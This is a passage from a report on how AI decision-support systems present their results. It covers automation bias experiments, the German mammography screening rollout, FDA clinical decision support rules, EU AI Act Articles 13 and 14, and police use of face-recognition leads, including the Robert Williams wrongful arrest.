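| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The version that showed evidence only on request, which was closest to Miller's proposal, had the worst average score. With only four estimates per person, chance could explain the differences in accuracy, but not the differences in time. About 63% of the people who had to ask for the evidence opened it for all four individuals. When they described their reasoning afterwards, they mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the individuals, compared with 3.1 for people without help. Removing the recommendation did not make them examine the case as closely as people working alone.

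Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. People who explored evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than those who saw only a recommendation, though they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle rather than 28.9. But recommendations reduced the amount of evidence people needed to report a theme. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias and argue that a system should not change how much evidence people require.

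Whether the shift does harm depends on the task. People working alone were very reluctant to report a theme (their criterion was about 1.16), so becoming slightly more willing to do so may have been an improvement. The same shift would be more worrying in a police face search.

### A "normal" tag and a late warning

A system can also give an answer only when its confidence is high. Kornowicz describes a 2023 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people saw recommendations only when the system was more likely than usual to be right, and over-relied less as a result. In a much larger example, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed examinations of 461,818 women by 119 radiologists in Germany's breast-screening programme. Two radiologists read each examination independently,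 and if either finds it suspicious, a conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

| Output | Share of examinations | When the radiologist sees it |
|---|---|---|
| "Normal" tag | 56.7% | In the worklist, before opening the images |
| None | About 42% | – |
| Safety-net warning | 1.5% | Only after judging the images unsuspicious |

The radiologist therefore sees any reassurance before any warning. The safety net shows nothing while the radiologist reads the images. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious but the system's score is very high, the safety net displays a warning and marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist must accept or reject the warning.

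Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for a warning. The warning appeared in 2,233 of these, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues state that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second reader might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct.

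These radiologists accepted 48% of the warnings, while the veterinary radiologists revised only about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the system. Both groups had formed their own view first, so the order alone can't explain the difference. The German warning was rare, pointed to a specific location and required a response, and the decision affected a real patient. Any of these factors may have made the radiologists more willing to look again.

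The "normal" tag affected which software some radiologists used, which the researchers had not planned for. Radiologists could choose between the AI-supported viewer and their usual software for each examination, and they could see the tag before choosing. Some read all the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, which could list them separately, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer initially couldn't enlarge all four images together, and because colleagues could compare notes on suspicious cases more easily if they had used the same software.

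This left the comparison group with a larger share of the examinations likely to show cancer, which made the AI look less useful than it was. Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis with one that weights each examination by the chance that the same radiologists would have made the opposite choice about using the AI viewer for a similar one. Suppose a pair of radiologists uses the viewer for 90 of 100 tagged examinations and 50 of 100 untagged ones. Each tagged examination gets a weight of 0.1 if it was read with AI and 0.9 if it wasn't, so the tagged examinations count as nine in each group. The untagged ones all get 0.5 and count as 25 in each group, which gives both groups the same mix of tagged and untagged examinations.

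| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in cancers found and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. Other adjustment methods gave similar results, but none is as reliable as random assignment. More than half of the extra cancers were at a very early stage (ductal carcinoma in situ), and some of these might never have caused harm.

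The study can't separate the effect of the tag from that of the warning, or show that a late warning works better than an early one. It does suggest that the tag changed how radiologists read. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 on those with no output, though the tagged ones were probably also easier to read. They did not follow the tag blindly, and found 20 cancers in examinations the system had tagged as normal. Even so, Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the AI group's cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the comparison group's, with 15% fewer recalls.

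### Output that radiologists switch on

Some radiologists already interpret the X-ray themselves before consulting AI, without software requiring it. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who used AI for chest X-rays every day, and 10 AI specialists. Several radiologists said they look at the X-ray, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the AI and return to the image wherever the two differ. Many wanted the output hidden at first, with a heatmap they could switch on and off over the original image.

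This resembles the procedure that the veterinary radiologists disliked, except that the Thai radiologists would not have to record a first diagnosis or follow the same order every time. Radiologists may accept the order more readily if they control it, and they may find it easier to change a view they haven't written down. The interviews can't confirm either idea, because they record what people say they do. A radiologist who is short of time could also switch the heatmap on immediately, which would have the same effect as a display that shows its answer at once.

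A switch also adds work. One of the AI specialists objected to even a single extra click, because a doctor who repeats a task 100 times has to click 100 times. The German safety net largely avoids this work, since its warning appeared in fewer than one in 100 examinations in the AI group.

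## Legal rules on how results are presented

In the United States, a program that suggests diagnoses to doctors can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device only if it shows a list of diagnoses rather than a single one. Since January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration has chosen not to enforce the device rules for some programs that show a single answer. European law does not regulate the number of answers but requires that users be able to interpret them. Police rules on face recognition mostly cover what officers may do after they see a possible match.

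### Four conditions for exemption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, some of which need its clearance or approval before sale. In December 2016 Congress exempted certain software that helps clinicians make decisions. The software has to meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests on samples, or signals or patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
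2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional need not rely primarily on them.

Criterion 1 excludes most medical systems that researchers have used to compare displays, because those systems analyse mammograms, X-rays or photos of skin. In one FDA example, software that ranks possible diagnoses by analysing the size and shape of an abnormality in an image is a device even though it shows a list. Software that advises patients is also a device, because Criterion 3 covers only advice to professionals. The form of the output therefore determines the legal status only of software that advises professionals and works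 from information such as symptoms and test results.

### Why a list could qualify and a single answer could not

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the FDA's first final guidance on the exemption, distinguished lists from single answers. In a webinar for developers, *Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance* (2022), FDA officials Fulmer and Paulsen explained that a list of diagnoses or treatments could meet Criterion 3, whether or not the software ranked it, but a specific diagnosis or a treatment plan for a particular patient could not. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger wrote that even a risk score for one disease counted as a specific output.

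The FDA's reason was automation bias. It thought people were more likely to over-rely on software that gives them one selected answer than on software that gives several options. It also gave weight to the statute's use of the plural "recommendations", as the law firm Covington observes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

Critics complained that the rule made developers offer alternatives even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best option, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). Sidley's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, published as soon as the guidance appeared in 2022, argues that a list of unlikely options could do more harm than good when one outcome is by far the most probable. Both firms advise companies affected by the rules, but the objection is sound.

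Suppose a program's first answer is right in 96 of 100 cases, and listing two alternatives would include the right answer in two more. The list can then add at most two correct decisions. If doctors abandon the right first answer in three of the 96 cases, they do worse with the list than with the first answer alone.

The experiments only partly support the FDA's assumption. Wrong single answers mislead people, including specialists, but the few relevant cases in the GPT-4 trial suggest that a wrong first entry in a ranked list can too. In image labelling, a list of ten beat a single answer on some difficult images and did worse on others. These results do not justify a general rule that lists are safer.

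### When only one option is appropriate

The FDA issued a revision on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. The agency still holds that a single specific output fails Criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to exercise "enforcement discretion", which means the software is still legally a device but the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA can withdraw that discretion later.

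The table shows the effect on software that meets the other three criteria.

| What the doctor sees | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A list of possible diagnoses | Can be exempt | Can be exempt |
| One diagnosis, with no other clinically appropriate option | Regulated device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements |
| One diagnosis, with other appropriate options left out | Regulated device | Regulated device |
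| A risk score for one disease | Regulated device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements in some cases |

One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. Suppose it shows a doctor one diagnosis, an underactive thyroid. The program meets Criterion 1 because it uses finished test results and occasional measurements, not images or continuous signals, and it meets Criterion 2 because those results are medical information. It fails Criterion 3 because it names only one diagnosis. It meets Criterion 4 if it provides the basis for the diagnosis and the doctor has time to review it. In that case, it fails only Criterion 3, so it qualifies for enforcement discretion.

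If the program reached its diagnosis by analysing an ultrasound scan of the gland, it would fail Criterion 1, so the FDA would regulate it whether it showed one diagnosis or several.

Whether a program qualifies for enforcement discretion can also depend on how far ahead it predicts. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of slides for developers by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), gives the example of a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. This program qualifies, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours fails Criterion 4 because the FDA considers that a doctor facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. The FDA does not specify how far beyond 24 hours a prediction must extend to qualify.

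### Who decides that there is only one option?

The National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. In practice, the developer has to make that judgment first, because software under enforcement discretion can reach doctors without prior FDA review.

A developer might show one diagnosis when its probability is above 95% and a list otherwise, which would resemble a prediction set. But doctors sometimes need to consider less likely diagnoses too. If a program gives a strained back muscle a probability of 97% and a spinal tumour 2%, a doctor may still need to ask about symptoms that would point to a tumour. The threshold would also depend on calibration, which can fail at a new hospital. A developer therefore needs evidence from the hospitals that will use the program, and a clinical judgement about which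 unlikely conditions are too dangerous to leave out.

The revision also moved the FDA's discussion of automation bias from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4, which concerns whether the doctor can check the software. In 2022 the agency had treated the bias as a reason to distrust single answers. The new placement fits the experiments better, since explanations helped most when people could verify the answer. It also gives the FDA less reason to treat software that gives a single answer as automatically failing Criterion 3.

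Presenting options as a list doesn't by itself satisfy Criterion 4. The FDA describes a program that reads a patient's records, including the radiologist's mammogram findings, and gives the doctor a list of follow-up options. The decision isn't urgent, and the developer states that it trained the program on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA still treats the program as a device because the doctor can't see which facts in the record it used, which of them mattered most, or whether the developer tested it on separate data.

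Criterion 4 still depends on how the developer intends doctors to use the software, and doctors may use it differently. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies the same problem in European device law, which uses the software's intended purpose to distinguish informing a decision from driving it, although the software's influence depends on how clinicians behave. The FDA says that some developers may need usability tests to show that they meet Criterion 4. A useful test would include wrong recommendations and count how often doctors reject them.

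### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include some systems for identifying people and some medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must give its expected accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. When appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups of people.

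The duties in Article 13 address several problems with confidence figures, but the information goes to the deployer, not necessarily to the person reading the result. A hospital could have the full instructions while its radiologists see only "malignant, 48%" on the screen. Article 13 does not require systems to show a list, a single answer or a confidence score.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to interpret its output correctly, to disregard or reverse it, and to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since warnings about an overconfident system did not measurably improve people's accuracy in the city-photo experiment. Article 14 also calls for suitable interface tools, which could help more if they make the evidence easy to check.

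Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two starting dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Medical devices may never come fully under these articles. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a separate proposal that would remove them from the high-risk requirements unless the Commission later applied specific ones.

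### Face-recognition candidates as leads

For remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a database from camera footage, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law deems it disproportionate, so the exception can cover some of the uses where a mistake does the most harm.

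How much a second check helps depends on how independent it is of the first. If each reviewer wrongly accepts a lookalike 30% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept one 9% of the time. If both are misled by the same resemblance, the figure could be as high as 30%. Article 14 requires separate verification but doesn't specify whether the reviewers may see the software's score or ranking first.

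American rules more often limit what a search result can justify. The FBI tells police who use its face-search service to treat the candidates as investigative leads, not positive identifications. A 2020 Washington State law bars police from using a face-recognition result as the sole basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion an arrest requires. Maryland adopted a similar rule in 2024.

Robert Williams's case shows how police can treat a lead as an identification despite a clear warning. After a thief stole watches from a Detroit shop in 2018, the Michigan State Police ran a face search on a still from the security video. They sent Detroit police a report with one candidate, Williams, shown in an old driving-licence photo. The report stated in capital letters that it was only a lead and did not give probable cause for arrest. A detective then showed a line-up of six photos, including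 that one, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams, and police arrested him outside his home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours, although he was innocent.

The line-up added little, although it looked like separate evidence. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor was comparing him with the same video. Suppose that, before a line-up, a suspect has a 20% chance of being guilty, and a witness would pick a guilty suspect 90% of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent suspect only 15% of the time, a pick raises the chance of guilt to 60%. But if a face search has chosen the suspect for his resemblance to the thief, the witness might pick him 60% of the time even if he is innocent. A pick would then raise the chance of guilt to only 27%.

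Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face-recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. Before they put a person suggested by the software in a line-up, they need independent, reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

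The line-up rule addresses the mistake in the Williams case more directly than the printed warning did, because it requires officers to find other evidence, while the warning only reminded them that they needed it. The rule's effectiveness still depends on how strictly officers judge that evidence. An officer who has already seen a candidate's face may give too much weight to a similar jacket or a home near the shop.
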